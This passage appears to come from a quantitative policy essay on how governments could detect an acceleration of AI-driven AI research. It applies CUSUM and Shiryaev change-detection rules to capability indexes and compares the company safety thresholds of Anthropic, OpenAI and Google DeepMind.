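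Acting on the largest total needs a higher threshold, since each series adds another chance of a false alarm. With K series, adding ln K to each threshold is roughly enough, which is 0.69 for two series and 2.3 for ten. In the standard example, this raises the delay in detecting a change in a single series from 4.1 quarters to 5.0 with two series and 7.0 with ten. Adding weak indicators to a dashboard therefore slows the detection of a change in any one series.

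The official can also divide the tolerated false alarms unequally. If 80% of them go to a trusted index and 20% to a doubtful one, the corrections are 0.22 and 1.61, so it takes stronger evidence from the doubtful index to raise the alarm.

Now suppose the official adds a second invented index with the same properties as the standard example and independent errors. The table gives average detection delays, with every rule set for one false alarm in 20 years:

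| Rule | Both series double | Only one series doubles |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM on one series | 4.1 quarters | 4.1 quarters if it is the right one |
| CUSUM on the sum of the log-likelihood ratios | 2.5 quarters | 7.6 quarters |
| Alarm when either CUSUM passes its threshold | between 2.5 and 5.0 quarters | about 5.0 quarters |
| Run all three tests with higher thresholds | at most 3.2 quarters | at most 5.5 quarters |

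Adding the ratios works well if both series double, because the information per reading rises from 0.78 to 1.56. If only one doubles, the other cancels its average contribution, so the alarm comes only when random variation raises the total high enough. An official who doesn't know which case to expect can run a CUSUM on each series and one on the sum, each set for one false alarm in 60 years. The delay is then never much longer than with the better of the two simpler rules.

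### When both series rest on the same models

Real AI indexes share many of their errors. For example, if OpenAI releases a model in December instead of January, several indexes rise one quarter early.

If the errors in the two invented indexes have a correlation of 0.5, adding the second index raises the information per reading only from 0.78 to 1.04. The best delay when both indexes double is then 3.4 quarters, compared with 2.5 if the errors are uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.8, the best delay is 3.8 quarters, barely better than with one index.

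Ignoring the correlation would also make false alarms more frequent. If a rule added the two log-likelihood ratios as if they were independent, a threshold meant to allow one false alarm in 20 years would allow one about every seven years at a correlation of 0.5 and about every five at 0.8. A single lucky model can raise both indexes, and the rule would count this as two independent pieces of evidence.

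Halme and Koivunen mention whitening as the remedy, which transforms correlated readings into uncorrelated ones but requires a reliable estimate of the correlation. With two equally noisy series, the official can use their sum and difference. If both double, the average change appears only in the sum. If one doubles, the change also appears in the difference, where part of the shared error cancels out.

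Shared errors can therefore make a change in one series easier to detect. When the errors in the two indices have a correlation of 0.5, subtracting half of the unaffected index's unexpected gain from the affected index removes part of the latter's error and raises the information per reading from 0.78 to 1.04. If the official already knows which series to watch, the delay falls from 4.1 quarters to 3.4.

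*TasteVal* makes this kind of comparison by plotting its compute multiplier against Epoch AI's index instead of the calendar. The multiplier doubled every 15.7 index points before GPT-5.2 and every 4.6 afterwards. A general speedup would have moved both measures and left the relation between them unchanged, so the break seems specific to the skill of running experiments or to how *TasteVal* measures it.

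### When the company supplies the readings

A company that supplies its own indicators might understate its progress to avoid restrictions or overstate it to impress investors, and honest staff can also be wrong. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. That was double their estimate from a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence, partly because one person's speed-up does not carry over to the whole company.

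In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was accelerating its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement is consistent with both 1.2 and 1.97, which call for very different levels of concern.

One robust detection method offers some protection against false readings by limiting how much any reading can contribute. In the standard example, a reported gain of 20 points has a log-likelihood ratio of 6.0, enough to pass the 20-year threshold of 2.76 on its own. If the official caps each contribution at 1, a false alarm requires at least three inflated readings. The cap also discards some information from honest readings, so real changes take a little longer to detect.

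Another method requires sources to agree. If at most one of three sources is false, the official can wait until two have raised an alarm. A single false source then can't trigger the response alone, or block it if the other two detect the change. But the official may have to wait for the slower of those two. Two sources don't give this protection, because when they disagree, the official can't tell from the numbers which is false. More generally, false sources must be a minority. Three indexes from one company count as one source here, because the same people could alter all of them.

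The official also needs a rule for missing readings. Ignoring them is reasonable only if the company is equally likely to withhold a result whether or not progress has accelerated. If it withholds results in 10% of ordinary quarters and 30% of fast ones, a missing reading has a log-likelihood ratio of ln 3, or about 1.1, which makes it stronger evidence of a change than an average reading at the doubled pace. The official could not know these percentages exactly, but could at least announce in advance that an unexplained gap will raise the running total.

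Outside access is better than any of these adjustments, if the outsiders can publish what they find. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post on the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, and it warns readers not to treat the exercise as robust formal oversight. At Anthropic, METR could state its main conclusions, but the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to check, but argues that the details would help others go faster.

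A government could avoid part of that conflict by inspecting the evidence confidentially. For Anthropic's automation index, inspectors could rate a random sample of 100 pieces of research work themselves. If Claude led 26% of the work, their estimate would have a standard error of about 4.4 percentage points. That is too imprecise to confirm the exact figure, but if the true share were only 10%, the sample would almost certainly show that 26% was too high.

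## Company thresholds for AI research automation, read as alarm rules

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework with a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. An official could adopt any of these thresholds as a stopping rule. None of the thresholds comes with a mean time to false alarm or an expected detection delay, and neither figure appears elsewhere in Anthropic's policy.

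### What the companies wrote

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 of 8 July, describes two ways of crossing the threshold. The first is that the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration". Overall AI capability must be improving twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as in the fastest extended period (at least three generations of models) it has seen without such help. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for much of the doubling, so that further acceleration seems likely. The doubling counts whether Anthropic observes it or expects it.

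Doubling here means two years' normal progress in one. If a normal year multiplies effective computing power by 9, a year at the doubled pace multiplies it by 81. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that the threshold refers to AI capabilities, not its researchers' productivity, because doubling researchers' output doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

OpenAI's threshold is a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks per generation as an example, so three months at that pace would produce about three generations. Google DeepMind's threshold has no number. A model crosses it if its use in AI development has led to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* takes OpenAI's wording from a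 framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's from one of September 2025.

Companies revise these thresholds often, so an official should check the current text before relying on one. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, dated 20 July, compares the other companies' wording with Anthropic's version 3.2, which was already out of date. The threshold in version 3.2 was easier to trigger than the later one because it did not require a comparison with the fastest extended period, and further acceleration only had to be possible rather than likely.

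### Five times trend for three months

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes a rule that all three companies should be able to accept: a model crosses the threshold if it makes AI progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. The test compares a company's latest record-setting model with an earlier one released at least three months before:

rate of progress = (latest score − earlier score) / time between releases.

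The rule triggers an alarm if this rate is at least five times the company's trend over a fixed past period, such as 2024. Outsiders can check the result using benchmark scores and release dates. A shared minimum would also reduce the pressure on careful companies to match their competitors' weakest threshold.

The paper applies the test to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in a system card (the technical document that accompanies a model) on 7 April 2026. Mythos scored 161 points, compared with 145 for Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier. That is a gain of 43.6 points a year. The baseline is the gain from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 16 points in 357 days, or 16.4 a year. The ratio is 2.66, far below the threshold of 5. Mythos would have needed a score of about 175 to reach it. The rule excludes Claude Opus 4.6, the nearest predecessor, because it came out only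 61 days before Mythos, but even against that model the ratio is only 3.29.

These scores come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses different benchmarks, so they are not comparable with Epoch AI's. They are also approximate, because the researchers had to read them from a PDF. If each score were wrong by one point, the main ratio could range from about 2.1 to 3.4, but the result would not change.

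The length of the comparison period matters more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scored 138, so Anthropic's models gained 7 points in the nine months to Opus 4.5, little more than half the baseline pace. Over the more than 13 months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Mythos, the pace was about 1.3 times the baseline. Mythos therefore passes a twofold test over four months but not over 13. Part of its large gain may have made up for the slow period before it.

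### Twelve months ahead of trend

Both numerical rules raise the alarm only after a delay. Five times the normal pace for three months produces 15 months of normal progress, and double the normal pace for a year produces 24 months. In either case, AI capability is 12 months ahead of trend when the alarm goes off. The 12-month period in the twofold rule is an interpretation, since Anthropic's policy specifies how large the speed-up must be but not how long it must last.

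If progress suddenly becomes k times as fast and the index has no noise, capability gains k − 1 months on the trend every month. The 12-month lead that both rules require then takes 12/(k − 1) months to build up, which is a year for a doubling, six months for a tripling and three months for a fivefold speed-up. Both rules raise the alarm at the same time if progress is at least five times as fast as before. If the speed-up is smaller, the fivefold rule never raises the alarm, because it requires the lead to build up within three months.

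A new model's score adds a further lag, because it reflects research done before that model was available to help. The faster research that the model makes possible will appear only in its successors' scores. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* acknowledges this lag and treats it as a reason companies should accept the rule, but it is a disadvantage for an official who wants an early warning.

Under the fivefold rule, noise is extremely unlikely to cause a false alarm. In the standard example, five times the trend is a gain of 18.75 points in one quarter, five standard deviations above the old average. A gain that large happens by chance about once in 3.5 million quarters, or 870,000 years.

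Now suppose the pace triples and stays there. The average gain becomes 11.25 points, and the distance to the threshold is

(18.75 − 11.25) / 3 = 2.5 standard deviations.

During a sustained tripling, the chance of passing the threshold in any one quarter is 0.62%, so the alarm would trigger about once in 161 quarters, or 40 years. A CUSUM rule with equally rare false alarms would detect the same tripling in about six quarters.

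The problem is the fivefold threshold, not the simple quarterly form. If the official kept that form but lowered the multiple from 5 to 2.8, the rule would give one false alarm in 20 years on average and would detect a tripling in 1.7 quarters. The fivefold figure comes from OpenAI's wording, not from a calculation like this one. It may well be the strictest threshold that all three companies would accept today, but a government that relied on it alone would miss most of the accelerations it should worry about.

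### Forethought's earlier warnings

A rule can also set the alarm threshold below the danger threshold. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), which its author calls a rough research note, puts the danger threshold at AI that could make a company's software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. Software progress means getting more from the same hardware. If the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality had been halving every 12 months, it would halve every four months at the faster rate. Forethought thinks this would probably require AI to automate more than three quarters of research tasks.

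Forethought proposes that an AI company sound an alarm when three years of normal software progress happen in 18 months and AI is plausibly the cause. The long period makes a false alarm from a lucky run less likely. If AI is very probably the cause, one year's progress in six months is enough. The company would measure its progress every two months and pause development when the alarm sounded, unless it already had strong protective measures, such as security that could stop a state from stealing its models.

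Both versions test for a doubling, but over different periods. The table applies them to the standard example, leaving aside the question of cause, and treats Anthropic's threshold as a test of the last four quarters. The official checks each rule every quarter, and the figures for periods longer than one quarter are approximate.

| Rule | Mean time to false alarm | Delay if the pace doubles | Delay if the pace triples |
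|---|---|---|---|
| Five times trend over one quarter | 870,000 years | 2,800 years | 40 years |
| Double trend over six quarters (Forethought, AI plausibly the cause) | about 350 years | 8 to 9 quarters | 3.5 quarters |
| Double trend over four quarters (Anthropic) | about 60 years | 6 quarters | 2.5 quarters |
| Double trend over two quarters (Forethought, AI very probably the cause) | 8 to 9 years | 3 quarters | 1.5 quarters |
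| CUSUM with the 20-year threshold | 20 years | 4.1 quarters | 1.7 quarters |

The four-quarter rule does surprisingly well. Page's CUSUM rule, with a mean time to false alarm of 60 years, would take about 5.5 quarters to detect a doubling, so it would save little time over the four-quarter rule. Anthropic's twofold threshold would be a respectable stopping rule if someone applied it every quarter to a public index with a fixed baseline. In practice, Anthropic assesses its models against the threshold in Risk Reports published every three to six months, and it chooses the baseline and judges the cause itself.

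Forethought's shorter period would produce a false alarm every eight or nine years if it relied on speed alone, so Forethought also requires stronger evidence about the cause. With that evidence, a company can use the shorter period and get an earlier warning. Suppose the pace of software progress rises steadily over two years until it has tripled. Without noise, the 18-month version raises the alarm after 21 months, three months before progress reaches the danger threshold. The six-month version raises it after 15 months, nine months before the threshold.

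Neither version can warn in advance if the pace jumps straight to three times its old level, so Forethought adds an alarm that doesn't depend on measured progress. The company gives each new model, say, ten research tasks to do on its own. If a model that fails half of them could not plausibly triple the pace of progress, then failing half rules out the danger. A model that passes may not be dangerous, but development would stop while a small group of employees tested how much it helped. This test can raise the alarm before the acceleration begins, but it will probably give many false alarms, because a model can complete ten tasks long before it transforms a company's research.

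### Did AI cause the acceleration?

Anthropic's threshold requires the company to separate the effect of automation from the effects of more staff, more computing power and generally higher productivity. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* suggests two checks. If AI is driving the acceleration, scores on tests of AI research should also be rising unusually fast. If computing power for training or experiments increased sharply at the same time, that may explain the acceleration instead.

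Even an agreed estimate of AI's contribution can give different answers, depending on the baseline. On METR's figures for Anthropic (1.9 times the earlier rate, with about 80% of the increase due to AI), the pace without AI would have been

1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 1.18 times the earlier rate.

Compared with that, AI has made progress only about 1.6 times as fast. Bot Mutiny reports that METR thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, so separating AI's contribution from other causes may matter in practice.

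The opposite can also happen. If harder research problems halved the pace and AI doubled it back to its original level, an official watching the index would see no acceleration. Under version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, this could have counted as a doubling.

Anthropic changed the threshold in July partly to exclude such cases, reasoning that other factors might continue to cancel out AI's contribution, so the pace could well remain steady. It also admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The new version is a better test for acceleration, but it can miss a company whose progress already depends on automated research. That company's pace could rise sharply if the other factors stopped getting worse, for example because it acquired many more chips. An official needs a separate measure of automation to detect such a company.

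Better evidence about the cause takes time to gather. Forethought suggests staff surveys and randomised trials, in which some researchers work with AI and others without it. Both measure individual productivity, not the pace of the whole company. METR's work at Anthropic took eleven weeks, and it was still uncertain afterwards how much AI had contributed.

An official who waits for the cause before raising the alarm therefore adds most of a quarter to the delay, even with excellent access. Forethought recommends that a company pause, at least temporarily, once it has made three years' progress in 18 months, and investigate the cause during the pause. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* adds that faster progress, whatever its cause, increases other risks such as cyberattacks. It makes sense to let speed alone trigger the alarm and to use evidence about the cause when choosing the response.

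### Release dates

A company can avoid crossing the fivefold threshold by releasing a model later. Suppose its new model is 30 points better than the last one and is ready after 120 days. With the baseline from the Mythos test, the ratio is 5.6. If the company waits another two weeks, the ratio falls just below 5 and there is no alarm, even though the model is the same.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* recognises this problem. It describes the date on which a model became available inside the company as preferable, but that date is often secret, so outside auditors might have to establish it. Successive models may also come out less than three months apart, in which case the rule compares the new model with an older one.

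CUSUM is less sensitive to small delays. In the standard example, the running total falls by 5.625 points for every quarter without a gain, so holding a model back for two weeks lowers the total by less than one point. The rest of the gain still counts when the model comes out. A six-month delay would be much more effective, because the total would fall by more than 11 points.

A company can hide an acceleration unintentionally by following its ordinary release schedule. According to The Indian Express, METR's data included three internal models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026 and had not released. A government that reads only public scores will therefore be several months behind the company.

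### Anthropic's alarm of November 2026

The speed-up estimates in Anthropic's system cards moved closer to the twofold threshold in autumn 2026. According to thezvi, the Claude Opus 5.5 card put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in September. Infobae gives 1.7 for the later Haiku 5.5, and METR's estimate of 1.9 followed on 5 November. The three estimates are not independent, because the later ones reuse most of the earlier data. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or to 3, so the observed pace could be on either side of the threshold.

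A few days later, Anthropic gave two different answers on whether it had met its threshold for AI research automation, which *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November, in an amended prospectus for its stock market flotation, it announced that the company had met the threshold. An earlier version had said only that this might happen imminently. Anthropic based the announcement on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on observations of current models. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, since the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research.

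Under Anthropic's policy, the alarm makes outside review compulsory for any Risk Report that covers models past the threshold and omits important information, but it does not commit the company to stop development. Anthropic also plans measures such as logging all critical AI development and analysing the logs for security threats. It promises to delay development only in limited circumstances, for instance if it has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, and its chair Max Tegmark have criticised the company for racing towards AI that can build itself.

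The alarm may also have come late. If the acceleration began in October 2025, where METR divides its data, the detection delay was about 13 months. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed its "early warning threshold". If they had, and the phrase refers to the twofold threshold, Anthropic raised the alarm almost four months late. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, also concluded from METR's findings and Anthropic's policy that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

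The threshold covers expected as well as observed progress, so the company can raise the alarm before the evidence is complete. This is an advantage over the fivefold rule, but outsiders can't check an expectation the way they can check a score. A company could also expect a doubling for years without one happening, or avoid predicting one when an alarm would be inconvenient.

Anthropic could make its expectation testable by publishing it as a forecast. With the baseline from the Mythos test, a doubled pace would add about 33 points to Anthropic's index in the year to November 2027, compared with 16 at the old pace. ETV Bharat quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promising a report on how fast the company is progressing and where it stands relative to the policy. If that report gives the baseline, the observed ratio and the expected gain, readers can use later scores to check whether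 the alarm was justified.

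## Setting several alarm levels from probabilities and costs

A company either has or hasn't met a threshold like Anthropic's, but a government can respond to a warning by degrees. Suppose it can demand data from AI developers, place its own evaluators inside them, or restrict the training of new models. Together these form an *escalation ladder*, a set of responses of rising cost, each with its own alarm level. To choose the levels, the official needs the probability that the pace has already changed and the cost of each kind of mistake, neither of which CUSUM uses.

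Albert Shiryaev solved this problem for a single response in the 1960s. His rule raises the alarm when the posterior probability of change passes a cutoff, which is determined by the costs.

### Updating the probability

Shiryaev's model assumes that if the change has not happened yet, it has a fixed chance h of happening in each period. With h = 0.03 and quarterly readings, the average wait for a change is about eight years. The official keeps track of p, the posterior probability that the change has already happened, and updates it in two steps. The first allows for a change during the new quarter:

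p̃ = p + (1 − p)h.

The second takes account of the reading. The official converts p̃ to odds, p̃/(1 − p̃), multiplies them by the likelihood ratio of the reading, and converts the result back to a probability.

Suppose the official starts at 5% and the standard example's index then has three fast quarters:

| Quarter | Gain | Likelihood ratio | Probability before the reading | Probability after it |
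|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.3 | 2 | 8% | 15% |
| 2 | 8.3 | 3 | 17% | 38% |
| 3 | 7.3 | 2 | 40% | 57% |

The chance h contributes only a few points each quarter. Veeravalli and Banerjee show that when false alarms are rare, evidence builds up at a rate equal to the information per reading plus |ln(1 − h)|. Here that rate is 0.78 + 0.03, so the readings supply about 96% of the evidence.

Even if the index carried no information, the probability that a change has happened would rise from 5% to above 55% in about six years, because a change is more likely to have happened as time passes. With real readings this doesn't happen in quiet times. If every gain were exactly 3.75 points, the probability would settle at just under 3%.

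### Act now or wait for another reading

Let a false alarm cost 1 and each quarter of delay after the change cost c. If the official raises the alarm now, it is false with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is 1 − p. If the official waits, there is a probability p that the change has already happened and the delay costs c. The official then faces the same choice again with a new probability p′. The lowest expected cost, V(p), therefore satisfies

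V(p) = min{1 − p, cp + E[V(p′)]},

where E stands for the average over the possible next readings. This is the *Bellman equation* of the problem.

V appears on both sides, so the official can't simply read off the answer. *Backward induction* gets round this by starting at the end. Suppose the official can wait for only one more reading and must then raise the alarm. The reading may move the probability up or down, but these movements cancel on average, so the chance that the alarm will be false is (1 − p)(1 − h). Waiting costs cp + (1 − p)(1 − h), which is less than 1 − p when

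p < h/(h + c).

Suppose the official can wait for two more readings. The best choice with one reading left is already known for every probability, so the official can average the cost of that choice over the possible values of the next reading and compare the result with the cost of acting now. Repeating the calculation for longer and longer horizons gives the rule for a watch with no end date. With h = 0.03 and c = 0.03, the cutoff is 50% with one reading left and 58% with two. In the standard example, it rises to about 91% when there is no end date.

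The simple formula, h/(h + c), is still a lower bound on the best cutoff. When the probability is below this bound, waiting one quarter and then raising the alarm is better than raising it now, so raising it now is never right. With h = 0.03, the bound is 50% when c = 0.03 and 9% when c = 0.3. The best cutoffs for the standard example are well above these bounds, at about 91% and 27%, because the next reading may show that an alarm would be a mistake. The bound is the best cutoff only if the readings carry no information.

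The best rule always has a single cutoff. Any fixed plan for responding to future readings has one average cost if the change has already happened and another if it has not, so its expected cost is a straight line in p. If the official waits, they pick the plan with the lowest expected cost at each p, so the cost of waiting follows the lower edge of these lines, which can only bend downwards. The cost of stopping now is also a straight line, falling from 1 at p = 0 to 0 at p = 1. Waiting costs less than stopping at p = 0, where an alarm would certainly be false, and more at p = 1, where waiting wastes a quarter. Because the waiting curve starts below the stopping line, ends above it and bends only downwards, it crosses the line exactly once, at the cutoff.

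### Three cutoffs

Put the cutoffs for the three responses at 10%, 35% and 55%. In the example, the official demands data after the first fast quarter, places evaluators after the second and restricts training after the third. These levels are only illustrative, but the Bellman equation shows which costs would justify them. A numerical solution for the standard example, with h = 0.03 and each response treated as a separate problem, gives these approximate figures:

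| Response | Cutoff | Best if a false alarm costs as much as | Mean time to false alarm | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand data | 10% | 1.6 quarters of delay | 2 years | 1.7 quarters |
| Place evaluators | 35% | 4 quarters of delay | 9 years | 3 quarters |
| Restrict training | 55% | 6.7 quarters of delay | 20 years | 3.9 quarters |

The cutoff is lower for a response that does less harm when taken by mistake. If a developer hands over figures that turn out to be unremarkable, it loses some staff time. If a government stops a training run by mistake, the developer may lose months of work and the public may stop believing the warnings. Being able to reverse a response also limits the damage, because the government can undo it once it discovers the mistake, although its credibility may take longer to recover than the training run.

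Most data demands under this ladder would be false alarms. The official makes the first one when the probability that the pace has changed reaches 15%, so there is still an 85% chance that it has not. It is sensible to accept these false alarms in exchange for an early look, provided the government says in advance that they will be common. If ministers present each demand as a discovery, the public will probably stop listening well before the official needs to restrict anything.

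Shiryaev's model triggers data demands and training restrictions about as quickly as CUSUM with the same mean time to false alarm. Its advantage is that it connects each alarm level to a stated cost.

A single gain of 12.5 points would raise the probability from 5% to 60%, past all three cutoffs at once. A one-off jump could easily produce such a gain, but the model includes only an ordinary pace and a doubled one, so it can't represent a jump. A government could guard against a false alarm by requiring two readings above the cutoff before it restricts training, but this would delay a justified restriction by at least a quarter.

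Treating the responses separately is also a simplification. Evaluators already inside a company can shorten the time needed to restrict training, which makes waiting less harmful. A full solution would put all three responses into one Bellman equation and let the value of each depend on which others are in place.

### Stepping back down

Shiryaev's problem ends with the alarm, but the official can keep updating the probability afterwards. Suppose the three fast quarters were luck and the next five gains are all 4 points. If the response doesn't affect the index, the probability falls from 57% to 42%, then 28%, 18%, 12% and 8%.

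If the government used the same cutoffs for lifting measures as for imposing them, it would lift the training restriction after one quarter, and a single reading that pointed to acceleration might bring it back. Imposing and lifting a restriction both take effort, so it makes sense to use lower cutoffs for lifting. With cutoffs of 30%, 15% and 5%, the government would lift the restriction after two quarters, withdraw the evaluators after four and stop demanding data after seven. It could also write these cutoffs into the original order, so that each measure lapses unless the readings justify keeping it.

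In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) give a more general argument for limits that move both ways. In their model, a firm is more willing to take risks than the regulator and knows more about whether a technology is harmful. They recommend an "adaptive sandbox", in which the firm can develop the technology without extra taxes up to a hard limit. The regulator loosens the limit as it becomes more optimistic and tightens it as it becomes less optimistic. This policy gives the regulator the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the firm learns privately, and the regulator never has a reason to go back on it.

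The hard limit protects against what they call weak optimism. As long as no disaster happens, the firm becomes steadily more confident and keeps going, even when a more cautious regulator with the same information would stop. This supports a limit that changes with the evidence, but it doesn't supply cutoffs for the ladder, because their regulator learns about harm rather than pace. Development is also irreversible in their model, so tightening the limit late can't undo what the firm has already built.

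### When a response changes the readings

So far we have assumed that the government's actions don't affect the readings, which is unrealistic for all three responses. *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes* (Banerjee, Liu and How, 2016) studies a controller, such as a robot's, whose actions affect what it observes. How informative each reading is then depends on the actions, and the actions that bring the most reward don't always reveal a change soonest. Using the ordinary best actions until an alarm sounds can therefore lose a lot of reward in the long run. The paper's proposed strategy uses two thresholds instead of one, and detects changes quickly without giving up much reward.

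A data demand can work like a lower threshold of this kind because it provides information. In the example, the probability is 15% when the government makes its demand. Suppose the figures from developers reduce the noise in the index from 3 points to 2. A gain of 8.3 points in the next quarter would then raise the probability to 72% instead of 38%, while an ordinary gain of 3.75 points would lower it to 3% instead of 9%. The official would learn sooner whether to escalate further or back down, which is a second reason to set a low cutoff for demanding data.

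A restriction on training has the opposite effect. Suppose it halves the pace of progress. The index would gain 1.875 points a quarter if no change had happened and 3.75 if the pace had doubled. With noise of 3 points, the information per reading falls from 0.78 to 0.20. A gain of 3.75 is now slight evidence that the pace doubled, with a likelihood ratio of 1.2. An official who kept using the old formula would calculate a ratio of 0.46 and conclude that the restriction had been unnecessary, even though the restriction was keeping the gains low.

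If the restriction held every developer to the same pace in either case, the official could not use the index to decide whether to lift it. The official would need other evidence, such as evaluators' measurements of how much AI was contributing to research inside the companies. It therefore seems unwise to restrict training before the evaluators are in place, even if a jump in the index passes both cutoffs at once.

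### Where the prior comes from

Nobody has a good way to choose h, the chance of an acceleration in a given quarter. One option is to estimate it from past accelerations. The Epoch Capabilities Index shows about one in the 18 quarters from the start of 2022 to the middle of 2026, which suggests roughly 5% a quarter. But if accelerations arrive at random, one event in 18 quarters is compatible with anything from about 0.1% to 30% a quarter.

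Experts don't narrow the range much. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite a 2023 survey by Karger and colleagues in which the 25th and 75th percentile forecasts of AI's tail risks differed by a factor of about 100. Those forecasts were about catastrophe, but there is little reason to expect much better agreement about acceleration. An August 2026 report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, finds the evidence of a recent speed-up mixed. IFP expects a dramatic acceleration to become more likely as companies approach full automation of AI research, but it doesn't rule out that the present trend would continue.

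Disagreement on this scale would change what the government does. The table applies the same three readings to three officials, whose starting probabilities and values of h both differ:

| Starting probability | h | After quarter 1 | After quarter 2 | After quarter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.4% | 1.5% | 3% |
| 5% | 0.03 | 15% | 38% | 57% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 32% | 65% | 82% |

The most sceptical official would not yet have demanded any data, while the most worried one would have restricted training after the second quarter. More readings would eventually lead them to agree. At the doubled pace, each quarter multiplies the odds by about 2.2 on average, so it takes about six quarters to make up for a hundredfold difference in the starting odds, which may be far too long in a fast takeoff.

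One way round the problem is to use a rule that needs no prior. Banerjee and colleagues note that the prior is often unknown in practice, and for such cases they suggest aiming to do as well as possible if the change happens at the very start, while keeping performance above a set floor if it never happens. A government could adopt this goal by deciding how much it is willing to lose to false alarms if AI progress never speeds up. It would still have to judge costs, but it would not need a forecast.

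The official could also keep the probabilities and publish them for several priors. A data demand might require only that the probability exceed 10% under one credible prior, while a training restriction might require that it exceed 55% under most of them. This wouldn't settle the disagreement, but it would prevent the response from depending on one person's choice of h without others noticing.

A larger h also raises the lower bound on the cutoff. With c = 0.3, raising h from 0.03 to 0.1 moves the bound from 9% to 25%, which oddly seems to mean that a government that expects a change soon should demand more evidence. This happens because Shiryaev's model treats an alarm one quarter before the change as completely false, so it favors waiting when a change is likely soon. A real government would usually welcome the extra quarter. For measures that take time to prepare, the official should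 therefore count a slightly early alarm as a small error, or none.

### Who sets the cost ratio

The cost ratio c matters as much as the prior, and readings can't correct a poor choice of c. Changing c from 0.03 to 0.3 moves the best cutoff in the standard example from about 91% to about 27%. An AI developer and the public have reason to argue for very different values of c, because the developer would bear much of the harm from a needless restriction and the public much of the harm from a late one.

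Statisticians can work out the likelihood ratios, but the cost ratio is a political judgement. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the thresholds in their own rules for responding to AI incidents also encode value judgements about different kinds of harm. They also accept that harms which are easy to count, such as deaths and property damage, fit into such rules more readily than diffuse ones. They offer their framework as an input to deliberation by legitimate decision-makers, not a replacement for it.

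Ministers are unlikely to have a view on whether c should be 0.15 or 0.25. It may be easier to ask them how many quarters of late detection would be as bad as one needless restriction on training. If they answer "about seven", the cutoff of 55% is roughly right. If they answer "thirty-three", or about eight years, it should be near 91%. Any government that announces a cutoff also implies an answer to this question, which its critics can work out.

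The model applies the same penalty, c, to every quarter of delay. If the harm from waiting grows quickly after the change, no single value of c is right.

### What published proposals say about triggers

IFP's report responds to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop the means to pace automated AI research. IFP interprets pacing as an if-then rule. The government would specify in advance which research activities pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power from those activities to safety research, defences against AI-driven disruption and wider use of existing AI.

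The report leaves the thresholds open and asks the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to develop them as part of a set of guidelines, with input from companies and outside evaluators. A footnote suggests some possibilities, which IFP says are illustrations and not proposals. They include a set rate of improvement on benchmarks that models have not yet saturated, an AI system that discovers an efficient way to break a widely used encryption method, and a series of incidents that together cause a certain amount of harm. IFP gives no probability at which the government should act and no tolerable rate of false alarms. Crossing a threshold would only trigger "consideration" of moving resources, so the hardest decision, whether to move them, would still have to be made after the alarm.

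IFP's advice on the less costly responses doesn't follow the order of the ladder. It wants government staff working inside AI companies now, without waiting for a trigger, but it opposes legally requiring companies to publish figures on research automation and prefers voluntary disclosure. It accepts that some sensitive information may be suitable to share only with the government. IFP favours measures that cost little or bring clear benefits even if the risks never materialise. In Shiryaev's terms, the cost of a false alarm is then almost zero, so the government can act at a very low probability. That argument seems to support requiring companies to give data to the government confidentially at least as well as it supports placing staff inside them.

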